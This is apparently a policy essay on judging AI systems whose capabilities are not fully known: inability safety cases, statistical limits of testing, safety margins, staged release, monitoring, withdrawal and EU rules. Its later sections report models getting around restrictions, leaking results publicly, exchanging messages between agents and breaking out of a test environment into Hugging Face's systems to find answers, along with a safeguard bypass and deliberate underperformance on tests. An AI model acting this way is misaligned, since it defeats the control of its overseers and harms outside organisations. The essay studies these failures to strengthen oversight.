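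Stating assumptions doesn't protect them from politics. In 2025, an executive order directed the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider the linear model for radiation. According to the essay, the order responded to no new health data and cited no evidence. Whoever chooses the default assumption largely determines the conclusion. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader made a more basic criticism, that refining risk assessments further and further could become a permanent excuse for delay. Both criticisms apply to AI, where a developer can always say that better tests are on the way.

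Toxicology's practice of setting explicit default assumptions is still worth borrowing, because it does not depend on models being like chemicals. A regulator could require analysts to assume that a new model can reliably do whatever its predecessors did occasionally, until tests give good reason to think otherwise. People could argue about that rule in public, and a developer who disagreed would know what evidence to produce.

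The EU's "no data, no market" rule for chemicals puts the burden of proof on the producer, and the same approach can apply to AI models. It gives the developer, who has the best access to the model, a reason to look for dangerous abilities. But the regulator has to specify evidence that a developer could realistically obtain. If nobody can show that a model lacks an ability, requiring that proof becomes either a ban or a formality. The essay also acknowledges that restricting systems that produce text and images can restrict free expression, a problem that doesn't arise with industrial chemicals.

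Exclusion lists may be the most useful idea to borrow from toxicology. For AI, the list could cover models that beat every tested model on a relevant measure, models trained by a substantially new method, models that people can download, and models that behave differently when they recognise a test. Each of these features removes a reason for trusting a default, so the developer would need evidence about the particular model, even though the feature doesn't prove that the model is dangerous.

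Toxicology's numbers do not transfer to AI models. Toxicologists can justify part of their factor of 100 from biology, but an AI evaluator who divided a score by 100 would have no such justification, and on many benchmarks the result would have no clear meaning. The statistical basis is also missing, because a threshold that protects against 95% of past models does not give 95% assurance about the next one. The assurance could come closer to 95% for models weaker than the best already tested, if the evaluator used them as skilfully as an attacker would.

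## What tests can show about the absence of a capability

A developer who can't rely on a default rule needs evidence about the particular model. That evidence usually comes from testers who give the model dangerous tasks, or harmless tasks that resemble them, and report that it could not do them. Developers who infer from these failures that the model is safe are making an inability argument. Such an argument can form the core of a safety case, of the kind already common in nuclear power and aviation. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains that reviewers of a safety case should presume the system unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

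### The premises of an inability argument

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, compare an AI system to a robber who might steal a diamond. An inability argument is like pointing out that the robber is an infant, so the diamond is safe even without a lock. The claim is a strong one: the system could not cause a catastrophe even if its developer removed every restriction and let anyone download it. Goemans and colleagues work out the same kind of argument in detail for cyberattacks. It has five main premises:

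1. The developer has identified the ways in which people, or the system itself, could cause the harm.
2. The test tasks stand for those threats, so a system that fails the tasks could not carry out the real thing.
3. The system fails the tasks.
4. The testers brought out the system's full ability.
5. All of this stays true for as long as the system is in use.

Goemans and colleagues describe a threat in which a person with no technical training uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure with the skill of an apprentice in cybersecurity. Testers can't let a model attack a real power grid, so they use capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string of characters. To set the pass mark, they measure how well novices and apprentices do on the same exercises with only an internet search to help them.

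The test results directly establish only that the system failed the tasks. An unknown capability can undermine any of the other four premises.

The list of threats is the hardest to complete. Goemans and colleagues divide cyberattacks into conventional ones, which experts can list from experience, and novel ones, which they can't. The template relies on the developer to watch for novel attacks after release, revise the safety case and withdraw the model if necessary. This plan responds to an ability but provides no evidence that the model lacks it. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that harm could spread faster than the developer reacts, and that a company has strong reasons not to withdraw a product.

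One recommendation for conventional attacks is to test at least the easiest threats, because a model that cannot help with a simple attack is unlikely to help with a sophisticated one. This assumption is reasonable for people but riskier for language models, whose abilities are more uneven, as their erratic results in *Humanity's First Exam* showed. A careful developer would therefore also test some hard attacks.

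A test task can also be a poor substitute for the threat. Clymer and colleagues give the example of testing whether an AI system could survive on the internet by earning money, by checking whether it can open an account on a site that pays for small online jobs. A system that failed this test might still earn money through an account opened by an accomplice. Developers under commercial pressure may also prefer tasks that their model does badly. Clymer and colleagues suggest asking independent experts to write a "risk case", the strongest argument that the system is dangerous, for regulators to read alongside the developer's safety case.

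To check for hidden abilities, Clymer and colleagues recommend fine-tuning the system on human demonstrations of the test tasks. They give several reasons why even this could fail:

- The system might be able to do the task by a method that the demonstrations don't contain.
- The training process might not work properly.
- The demonstrations might be too few or too similar.
- A sufficiently advanced system might resist the training.

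They consider a failure to elicit a capability through reinforcement learning weaker evidence that the capability is absent, because reinforcement learning strengthens successful behaviour without directly encouraging an intelligent search for it. Goemans and colleagues add that a hostile government may have a private database of software flaws to train on that the testers lack. Their template lists two causes of inadequate elicitation, insufficient effort by the testers and deliberate underperformance by the model. It gives no evidence for its assumption that these are the only important causes.

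The last premise fails if users improve the system or if the system learns from its work. The developer can track new scaffolds and retest the system, but this protects people only if the developer can still withdraw the model.

Small doubts about each premise can add up to a large doubt about the whole argument. Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as either true or false, and suggest that later versions attach probabilities. If an analyst is 90% sure of each of the five premises, and the doubts are independent, the chance that all five are true is 0.9^5, or 59%. To be 95% sure of the whole argument, the analyst would have to be about 99% sure of each premise. If a premise is false, the developer can no longer attribute safety to the system's inability to cause harm, though harm may still not occur if no one tries to cause it.

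### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails a task n times in a row, and the attempts are independent. If its true success rate is p, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − p)^n. By convention, the 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Statisticians call it the rule of three.

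| Failures in a row (n) | Exact 95% upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

A system that fails all 300 trials of a test could still have a true success rate of about 1%. If the rate were higher, fewer than one in 20 such experiments would end without a success.

Even a 1% success rate matters when attackers can make repeated attempts. If the true rate is at the upper bound, an attacker who makes as many attempts as the tester did has a 95% chance of at least one success, whatever the value of n. An attacker who makes a tenth as many has a 26% chance. To keep an attacker's chance below 1%, the tester needs about 300 times as many attempts as the attacker, all of which fail. That is 3,000 attempts for one person who tries ten times, and 30 million for 10,000 people who each try ten times.

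The number of trials can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. If the 300 failures came from 15 hacking exercises with 20 attempts at each, they are good evidence about those 15 exercises, but the sample for generalising to other exercises is only 15. The exact bound is then 18%, so the model might solve almost one in five exercises of the same kind if it had 20 attempts at each. Even that bound assumes that the testers drew the exercises at random from a larger collection, but they normally choose or write them.

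A more serious limitation is that p depends on how the model is used. Let p(m) be the success rate with method m, a combination of prompts, tools, computation and further training. Testers who use one method throughout learn about p(m) only for that method. A hazard analyst needs the highest p(m) among all the methods an attacker could feasibly use, and repeating the testers' method puts no upper bound on p(m) for the others.

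The password-locked models show how much success rates can differ between a tester and another user. If such a model fails 3,000 times without its password, the tester can correctly conclude that its success rate without the password is probably below 0.1%. Someone who knows the password may still succeed most of the time. Another 27,000 failures would lower the tester's bound to 0.01% but would not change the success rate with the password.

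Testers could try to solve this problem by sampling methods as well. If they drew 20 methods at random from those that users will try, and none worked, the upper bound on the share of working methods would be 14%. With thousands of users, even a much smaller share would let some of them succeed. A random draw is also impossible, because it would have to include methods that nobody has invented yet. Measured elicitation gaps are better evidence of how much one method can miss than any number of extra trials.

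### Working out a safety margin

A safety margin between the measured score and the dangerous level, like the buffer that Davidson and colleagues suggested, allows for ability that the tests missed. Clymer and colleagues recommend measuring ability on a continuous scale, using easier versions of the dangerous task and its component parts. These show how close a model is to succeeding, which a score of zero on the full task doesn't. For example, a model that never completes an attack might still exploit a flaw if told where to look.

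In the following example, all the numbers are invented. A developer finds that a model completes about half of the hacking tasks that would take an expert two hours. Security specialists have decided that the model would become dangerous if it could do the same with 16-hour tasks. The developer multiplies the measured score by an allowance for what the testers missed, then by the growth that new tools and training techniques might bring before the next test:

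attainable task length after t months = S × E × 2^(t/d)

S is the measured score of two hours, E is the allowance for missed ability, and d is the number of months new techniques would take to double the length of task this model can complete. The next test is due in six months.

| Allowance for missed ability (E) | Doubling time (d) | Attainable at the next test | Time until the 16-hour threshold |
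|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 months | 8 hours | 12 months |
| 2 | 3 months | 16 hours | 6 months |
| 4 | 6 months | 16 hours | 6 months |
| 4 | 3 months | 32 hours | 3 months |
| 8 | any | over 16 hours | none |

In every row, the measured score is one-eighth of the threshold, only three doublings below it. On the most favourable assumptions, the model reaches the threshold six months after the scheduled test. If the testers missed three-quarters of the attainable task length and techniques improve quickly, the model becomes dangerous halfway through the interval between tests, and if they missed seven-eighths, it is already dangerous.

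A developer who isn't sure which row applies can test again sooner, or search more thoroughly now to justify a smaller allowance for missed ability. The calculation's weakness is that someone has to estimate E and d. Researchers can base the estimates on how much earlier models improved with better techniques, though a new technique may help this model more. A large allowance will also impose precautions on some models that don't need them, as toxicologists' uncertainty factors do with some chemicals.

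Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a safety case includes a buffer for a year of expected improvements in scaffolds and prompts, and for additional training with more than 10% of the computation used in pretraining. Once improvements exceed the buffer, the developer has to prepare a new case. The training allowance is large compared with the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed, but the amount of computation is a poor guide to the size of the improvement, so the developer still has to estimate what such training could achieve. Buhl and colleagues present the sketch only as an illustration and don't claim that such a safety case would be adequate.

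### What developers and the EU code require

According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), seven of the twelve developers with published policies in December 2025 had committed to bringing out their models' full capabilities during tests. OpenAI's policy calls for the best available scaffolds, the most capable settings and a version of the model that rarely refuses requests. It also states that any single round of elicitation gives "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use. This wording is more accurate than that of Amazon's policy, which promises "maximal capability evaluations" that determine the outer bounds of its models' critical capabilities.

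Several policies tie the testing effort to a likely attacker. Microsoft's policy requires testers to extrapolate from their own resources to those of the attackers they are worried about. Meta takes account of the tools attackers might use, and may also consider their money and access to laboratories. The Emirati company G42 may test models built for Arabic or Hindi in those languages, which is a sensible precaution because the GPT-4 hacking agent had trouble with a description in Chinese.

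At that time Anthropic's policy required testing versions of its models without safety training that could hide an ability, since users might bypass the safeguards or someone might steal the model. The scores had to be "sufficiently far below" the danger thresholds, which left the size of the margin to the company's judgement. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists later changes to the policy, including new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons.

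Some limits in these documents don't measure capability. xAI's policy accepts a model for release if it answers fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. Fifty-nine refusals in a row would support the conclusion that a model meets this limit, at the 95% confidence level, if the questions were a random sample of the relevant kind. They would show how often the model refuses when people ask in that way, but not whether it knows the answers.

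The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more specific about elicitation. Developers who sign it must use methods that are at least state-of-the-art and that minimise the risk of bringing out too little of a model's ability or being deceived by a model that underperforms on purpose. The methods it names include fine-tuning, better prompts, tools, scaffolds and changes to the amount of computation the model can use while answering. Developers must also define measurable risk levels in terms of capabilities, including at least one level higher than the model has reached, which prevents them from running out of thresholds as their models improve.

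The code requires developers to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must be appropriate to the risk and account for uncertainties such as improvements after the assessment, inadequate elicitation and safeguards that people get round, but the code does not prescribe its size. Developers must also act before proceeding if a risk will foreseeably become unacceptable soon. In the invented example, this could apply to a model that was below the threshold when tested but likely to cross it before the next test.

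### Models that recognise a test

All this evidence is weaker if a model behaves differently under test, because more trials of the same kind repeat the same error. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in tests before release, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. Testers can therefore no longer assume that a model treats a test like ordinary work. A model that considers it might be in a test does not necessarily underperform, and a tendency to recognise tests of behaviour need not affect scores on tests of ability. Testers can look for signs of underperformance in a model's written reasoning, though this may become less dependable. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many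 of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated. Fine-tuning on good demonstrations remains a useful check for hidden abilities.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic argued in its August 2026 risk report that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by acting against their developers' intentions. Its first supporting claim was that the models probably lacked strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. The report listed among its limitations that these capabilities might be stronger than Anthropic believed or might change suddenly as models grew, and that the models might recognise tests more often than Anthropic realised.

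Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

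That last doubt matters most for an inability argument. If a method would probably report low risk whether the risk was low or high, its report is only weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose, with invented figures, that an assessment reports low risk 95% of the time when the risk is low and 70% of the time when it is high. After such a report, someone who had thought the two equally likely should lower their estimate of the chance of high risk from 50% to 42%. If the assessment instead reported low risk only 5% of the time when the risk was high, the estimate should fall to 5%. The reviewers could still agree with Anthropic's conclusion because they had other reasons to think the models were limited.

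The review was fairly brief and relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed passages, but Jurkovic and colleagues state that the company made no redactions and that none of their conclusions changed during its checks. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have assumed.

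METR has found similar gaps between a conclusion and its support in another part of Anthropic's reports, on AI systems automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the February 2026 edition did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. METR had access to much more internal information for its November review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). That review agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A developer can therefore correctly judge that its models are not yet catastrophically dangerous but misjudge how much margin is left.

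Cotra (2026) says in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't usually make structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders could clearly confirm or refute. She also considers it hard to put a confident limit on the risk, even for a period of months. An explicit list of premises would at least let a reviewer see which claim to challenge.

### A first step that expires

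Goemans and colleagues begin with inability because it is the simplest and best understood argument that a model is safe, and because developers were already relying on it, often without saying so. The argument does not require anyone to predict how a model will behave or to trust safeguards that a user might get round. Clymer and colleagues rate it as practical with existing methods and potentially strong enough by itself, provided the margin is large. Their example is OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2, which is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. A developer may need only an inability argument for a small model far weaker than others already in wide use.

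But they rate it as weak for very capable systems. A system that could automate half of all cognitive work, measured by economic value, would probably have some of the abilities the argument has to rule out, such as earning enough money online to keep copies of itself running. If it did, better elicitation couldn't fix the argument, because its conclusion would be false.

Testers may become unable to make the argument some time before that, because they run out of tasks that a model fails. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) tried it on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly establish an upper limit on its capabilities. The model solved some tasks that METR had not seen any public model solve, and METR could not establish a limit without developing more hard tasks. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects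 lasting several weeks. It based this judgment partly on the trend from earlier models and on information from Anthropic. It had also seen the model misread subtle instructions and choose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task.

That judgement may well have been correct, but it was no longer an inability argument, which relies mainly on a model's failure on representative tasks. Long tasks are also slow and expensive to build. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure as they improved.

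Clymer and colleagues expect developers to turn next to control arguments, which claim that a system cannot cause a catastrophe under the restrictions its developer has imposed. Testers have to show that the system and its users can't evade the restrictions, much as they do when testing for inability, by having skilled people try and fail. An undiscovered ability can defeat this argument too, but the developer can inspect and strengthen the restrictions, whereas an inability argument offers no protection once the model turns out to have the ability.

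## Limiting exposure, monitoring use and reopening the analysis

A developer who cannot establish the limits of a model's capabilities can still decide how many people use it, what it can access and how quickly someone can stop it. This strategy assumes that the list of hazards is incomplete, and aims to keep the loss from a missing hazard small and let people notice and correct the omission before the loss grows. Doctors reason the same way when they give a new drug to one volunteer at a time.

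| Measure | What it means | What it needs in order to work |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Giving a model to a few users first, and to more as evidence comes in | Early users who resemble the later ones, and a developer willing to stop |
| Limits on permissions | Restricting the accounts, tools and network connections a system can use | Software that still enforces the limits if the model is more capable than expected |
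| Monitoring after release | Watching how people use the model and what it does | Access to the records, and someone with the authority to act on an alarm |
| Triggers for reanalysis | Events, named in advance, that reopen the hazard analysis | A way to find out that the event has happened |
| Withdrawal | Ending access to the model | Control over every running copy |

The building-materials firm could limit the assistant's permissions. Its clerk can check about 200 entries a week, so the manager could set the accounts software to stop the assistant after 40 changes a day. The assistant would then make at most 200 changes in a five-day week, and the clerk could compare all of them with the invoices before approving payments. But this limit wouldn't prevent the loss caused by emailing a confidential file to the wrong customer, since one message is enough to cause it.

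More generally, correction works only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to stop < time until the damage is beyond repair

Monitoring shortens the time to notice, clear rules about who may order a shutdown shorten the time to decide, and technical control over the running copies shortens the time to stop. The right-hand side depends partly on the model's abilities, so the strategy doesn't fully avoid the problem of unknown capabilities. If an agent can do in an hour what its developer expected to take a week, the planned response will be too slow.

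### The case for learning from deployment

OpenAI releases a system, studies how people use it and applies the lessons to the next one, an approach it calls iterative deployment. *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company once expected artificial general intelligence, an AI able to match people at every cognitive task, to arrive in a sudden jump. In that case, developers could learn little about it from earlier systems, and the best preparation was to treat each of those systems with more caution than its apparent power warranted. OpenAI says this is why it initially withheld GPT-2 in 2019. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, and argues that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety" because the developer learns about misuse from each release and society has time to adapt while people enjoy the benefits.

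Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, praised most of the document but accused the company of rewriting its history. OpenAI in fact released GPT-2 in stages over nine months, starting with the smallest version. A developer can therefore release in stages without believing that progress is smooth.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) provides good recent evidence for the approach. It describes a model built to work alone for long periods, which OpenAI gave to a limited number of its own staff. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often looked for a way round it, which OpenAI's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that reviews the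 whole sequence of actions and can pause a session, because steps that each look acceptable can together lead to something nobody would have approved.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of the earlier cases. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access and saw no serious circumvention in the following weeks. The replay was a modest test because OpenAI had designed the safeguards around the same kind of failure. Still, nobody needed to have predicted the failures for OpenAI to pause access and add the safeguards.

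The argument about adaptation concerns people outside the company. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, recommends giving capable models to defenders before attackers get them, so that defenders have time to find and repair software flaws. On this view, who gets access first matters as well as how many people get it. Anthropic followed this approach when it gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations. But extra time helps only if people use it to prepare. US health officials were due to update their framework for screening synthetic DNA orders in August 2025, and CSIS reports that the update was still unfinished in 2026.

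### Harms that outrun correction

In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Mowshowitz considered OpenAI's document strong given its assumptions but strongly disagreed with several of them. The assumption that steady progress produces manageable surprises is questionable, since an attack with ten steps can start to succeed quite suddenly.

A trial with no serious incidents is also only limited evidence that a larger release will be safe. Suppose n people use a model and none of them causes a serious incident. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be about 3/n per user. A next stage with g times as many users could then bring about 3g incidents, which is three for a group of the same size, six for one twice as large and 30 for one ten times as large. A company can refund 30 mistaken payments, but 30 successful attacks on hospitals would be unacceptable, as would a single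 release of a dangerous pathogen. For harms this severe, a developer needs some other reason to believe that the rate is far below 3/n.

Developers tend to choose staff, paying partners or vetted researchers as early users. This makes the first stage of a release safer but also a poor test of misuse, because these users are unlikely to attempt a crime. Their use can still reveal a good deal about accidents.

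Some mistakes can't be undone even when people respond quickly. During the trial of OpenAI's long-running model, staff told it to post some research results only on an internal channel. It got around its restrictions and submitted the results to a public website. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other people had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries in a public competition cite it. The leak was harmless because it contained only a way to train small language models in fewer steps, but a leak of customer records would have been just as hard to reverse.

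OpenAI accepts that a model's risks may one day outweigh its benefits. It might then keep the model in a secure setting, limit it to trusted users, or release tools the model developed instead of the model itself. The company's disagreement with its critics is partly about when that point comes. An analyst can make some progress by sorting hazards by how severe the first losses could be. A limited release is a reasonable way to learn about hazards whose early losses would be small and repairable. If the first loss could be catastrophic, the developer needs safeguards that work before anyone has learned anything from use.

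### The July 2026 evaluation incident

Staged release treats exposure before the first stage as close to zero. That assumption failed at OpenAI in July 2026, when several models it was testing for hacking ability got out of their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the main activity to an internal research model. In an update to its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it had never intended to release that model and had since deactivated it. A regulator who examined only finished products would therefore never have seen the model.

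The conditions that made the test informative also made it dangerous. To find out the most its models could do, OpenAI ran them without the filters and other safeguards it uses for customers, and some agents used a great deal of computation. Testers looking for hidden abilities should broadly do the same. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the software and instructions it uses in ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. Testers may not want to use those instructions, which could also lower the measured ability. But strict isolation and outside monitoring need not affect the score, so testers can use them in even the most demanding tests.

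The choice of tasks also mattered. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those may have had no solution. Agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to exchange messages, and 93% of the tasks they discussed were among those 198. An inability argument depends on tasks that a model fails, but a persistent model that keeps failing may look for answers elsewhere. Evaluators now have to plan for what a model may do after it fails.

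OpenAI had monitors that checked models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it had not applied them to these tests. It estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too favorable, because OpenAI made it after learning what had happened. There had also been earlier warnings. In late May, a team noticed forbidden internet access and messages between agents. After an outage in early July, security staff made repairs and testing resumed, but the people leading that work did not understand what the agents' messages meant. In STPA terms, the controller lacked feedback that someone else in the company had.

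The delay was long compared with the speed of the attack. The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems on July 11, and Hugging Face announced a break-in on July 16. OpenAI's own alarm came on July 19, and OpenAI connected the two events the next day.

OpenAI afterwards paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. The company now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part in the incident, use tools in reinforcement learning or tests. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, so stopping is the default when they are unsure. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* puts the extra computation these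 measures require during development at 20%. The same article reports that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed cases in which models reached real organisations during evaluations.

A hazard analysis should begin before the first training run in which a model can use tools. According to METR, OpenAI's policy in December 2025 required safeguards against harm during development once a model reached "Critical" capability, the policy's highest level. But a company learns whether a model has reached that level partly by testing it, so containment has to be in place before the results are known.

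### Two models withdrawn and restored

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released the same underlying model to the public as Fable 5, with strong safeguards, and to a small number of partners as Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for defensive security work. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting either. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order covered access by any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

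The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and replies, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the commerce secretary confirmed that the controls had been lifted. Some American organisations had already regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved it on June 26.

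The withdrawal mechanism worked. Anthropic removed a widely used product at short notice, changed its safeguards and restored it within three weeks. It could do this because the model ran only on computers that Anthropic or its cloud partners controlled. But although the order was about foreign users and was meant to improve security, the withdrawal also cut off Americans and took a defensive tool away from people who were repairing software. Finer controls, such as verified accounts for different groups of users, would have reduced both problems. The new classifier also flags more harmless programming requests, which then go to an older model.

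It is harder to decide whether the evidence justified a withdrawal. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and that applying the same standard across the industry would halt new releases. It later found that every model it tried, including several much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the claim is specific enough for others to check. If it is right, the withdrawal deprived attackers of very little. But officials who saw the first report could not have known whether the bypass was an isolated fault or the first of many, and a temporary suspension is a reasonable response to that uncertainty.

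Much of the dispute arose because nobody had agreed in advance what would justify a suspension. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each bypass by how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. Such a scale would help with known bypasses, but monitoring would still be needed to find abilities that nobody had noticed. Anthropic keeps customers' Fable data for 30 days for this purpose and acknowledges that the policy has real downsides with customers.

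### Models that nobody can recall

Kimi K2.7, one of the models that reproduced the demonstration, belongs to a Chinese family of models with downloadable weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run a copy. An order to Kimi's developer could not have removed the ability from copies people already had.

Publishing the weights weakens nearly every measure in the table. The developer can't see how people use their copies, end their access or add a classifier to those copies. Users choose the permissions and can train away the model's refusals. A trigger can still reopen the analysis, but the remaining remedies are outside the model: warning likely victims, repairing the software it can attack, or deciding not to publish the next model's weights. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, a bill in the US Congress,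 the AI Kill Switch Act, would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models. A developer could meet that requirement for models on its own servers but not for copies that other people have downloaded.

The developer can still stage the release by hosting a model for some months before publishing its weights, which the EU's code of practice lists as an example of a safety measure. During that period, the developer can learn what ordinary users do with the model, but not what people will do once they can retrain it. OpenAI therefore recommends that before sharing weights, developers consider a reasonable range of ways a malicious person could modify the model. The most direct way is to try those modifications first, including fine-tuning on the kinds of data an attacker might have.

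The permanence of published models also has advantages. Hugging Face used open-source models to investigate the July attack, and CSIS reports that AI helped it reconstruct more than 17,000 events in hours instead of days. No company or government could have switched those models off during the investigation, whereas defenders using Mythos 5 lost access to it in the middle of their work. This is a good reason to publish models whose dangers people understand fairly well, but a weaker reason to publish the most capable model yet, which is the most likely to have an ability nobody has found.

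### What should reopen the analysis

A trigger for reopening the analysis has to be something a person can notice, which rules out "the model has gained a dangerous ability". Analysts can instead use events that often accompany such a gain, most obviously the replacement of the model. The table compares six other events with the EU code's grounds for requiring developers to revise a model's safety report. The code's text is in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

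| Trigger | Main weakness | Treatment in the EU's code |
|---|---|---|
| New scaffold | Outsiders may build one without telling the developer | Not named, but it counts if it makes earlier tests materially misleading |
| New tool access | Customers may add tools privately | Named as a ground for revision |
| Fine-tuning | Invisible to the developer once people have the weights | Named, as further training after the main run |
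| Incident | Somebody has already suffered harm, or nearly did | Serious incidents and near misses count, including those involving similar models |
| Elapsed time | New techniques do not arrive on a schedule | An update every six months for a company's most capable models, with exceptions |
| Forecast | It may be wrong, and it covers only abilities that someone thought to predict | Expected changes in capability count |

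The code also requires developers to state the foreseeable conditions under which their case for safety would no longer hold, and to revise the report if one of them occurs. This closely resembles Leveson's advice to record the assumptions that safety depends on. For GPT-4 in 2023, one such condition might have been that someone connects the model to a terminal and it exploits a known flaw. The experiment by Fang and colleagues would have met that condition.

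To notice such events, developers must keep monitoring a model after they put it on the market. The code suggests collecting user feedback, rewarding people who report faults, and watching public forums, software repositories and known malware. Developers must normally also give independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Outsiders who invent a better scaffold can then try it on the model, and the developer has a reasonable chance of hearing about the result.

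A developer that deliberately changes a model must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. For events outside the developer's control, the code allows "a reasonable amount of time" after the developer learns of them, during which a new scaffold could spread widely. The six-monthly update has a larger gap, because a developer may skip it if the model's capabilities, propensities and permitted tools have not changed. The update is most useful for finding abilities that the last tests missed, but a developer that relies on those tests will tend to conclude that nothing has changed. Exempting a model only after retesting it with the best current methods would be safer.

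A developer must send a first report within two days if its model contributed to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or fundamental rights. Each period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved. Under this rule, the five days for the July incident would have begun around July 20, nine days after the break-in and about eight weeks after staff first saw forbidden internet access. A short deadline is therefore of limited use without monitoring that promptly detects the model's involvement. The AI Kill Switch Act has a different gap, because its reporting duty applies only to events outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", so an escape during an evaluation would apparently not count.

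### The European dates now in force

The code is voluntary, but it offers one way to comply with duties that the EU's AI Act has imposed on developers of the most advanced models since August 2, 2025. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes the powers the Commission gained a year later. The Commission can demand information and access to a model, order a developer to reduce risks, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The Commission prefers to begin with technical discussions and use these powers only when discussion is not enough.

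Rules for particular high-risk uses will apply later than planned under the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that came into force on July 27, 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules will apply from December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The original dates were August 2, 2026 and August 2, 2027, respectively. The Commission also has to publish guidance on monitoring after sale, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026).

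For now, the developer of a general-purpose model has enforceable duties to watch for new risks, while a firm that builds a recruitment tool on it does not yet have to meet the high-risk rules. The developer may not know what tools and data the firm has given the model. Until the high-risk rules apply, developers would be wise to get that information through their contracts with customers.

### Acting on a forecast

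A company can also write its safety policy so that a forecast can trigger stronger safeguards. For example, a policy might have a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research, which applies if the company either observes such a speed-up or expects one. The company would then have to strengthen its safeguards once it expected its next models to cross the threshold, even if its current models were below it.

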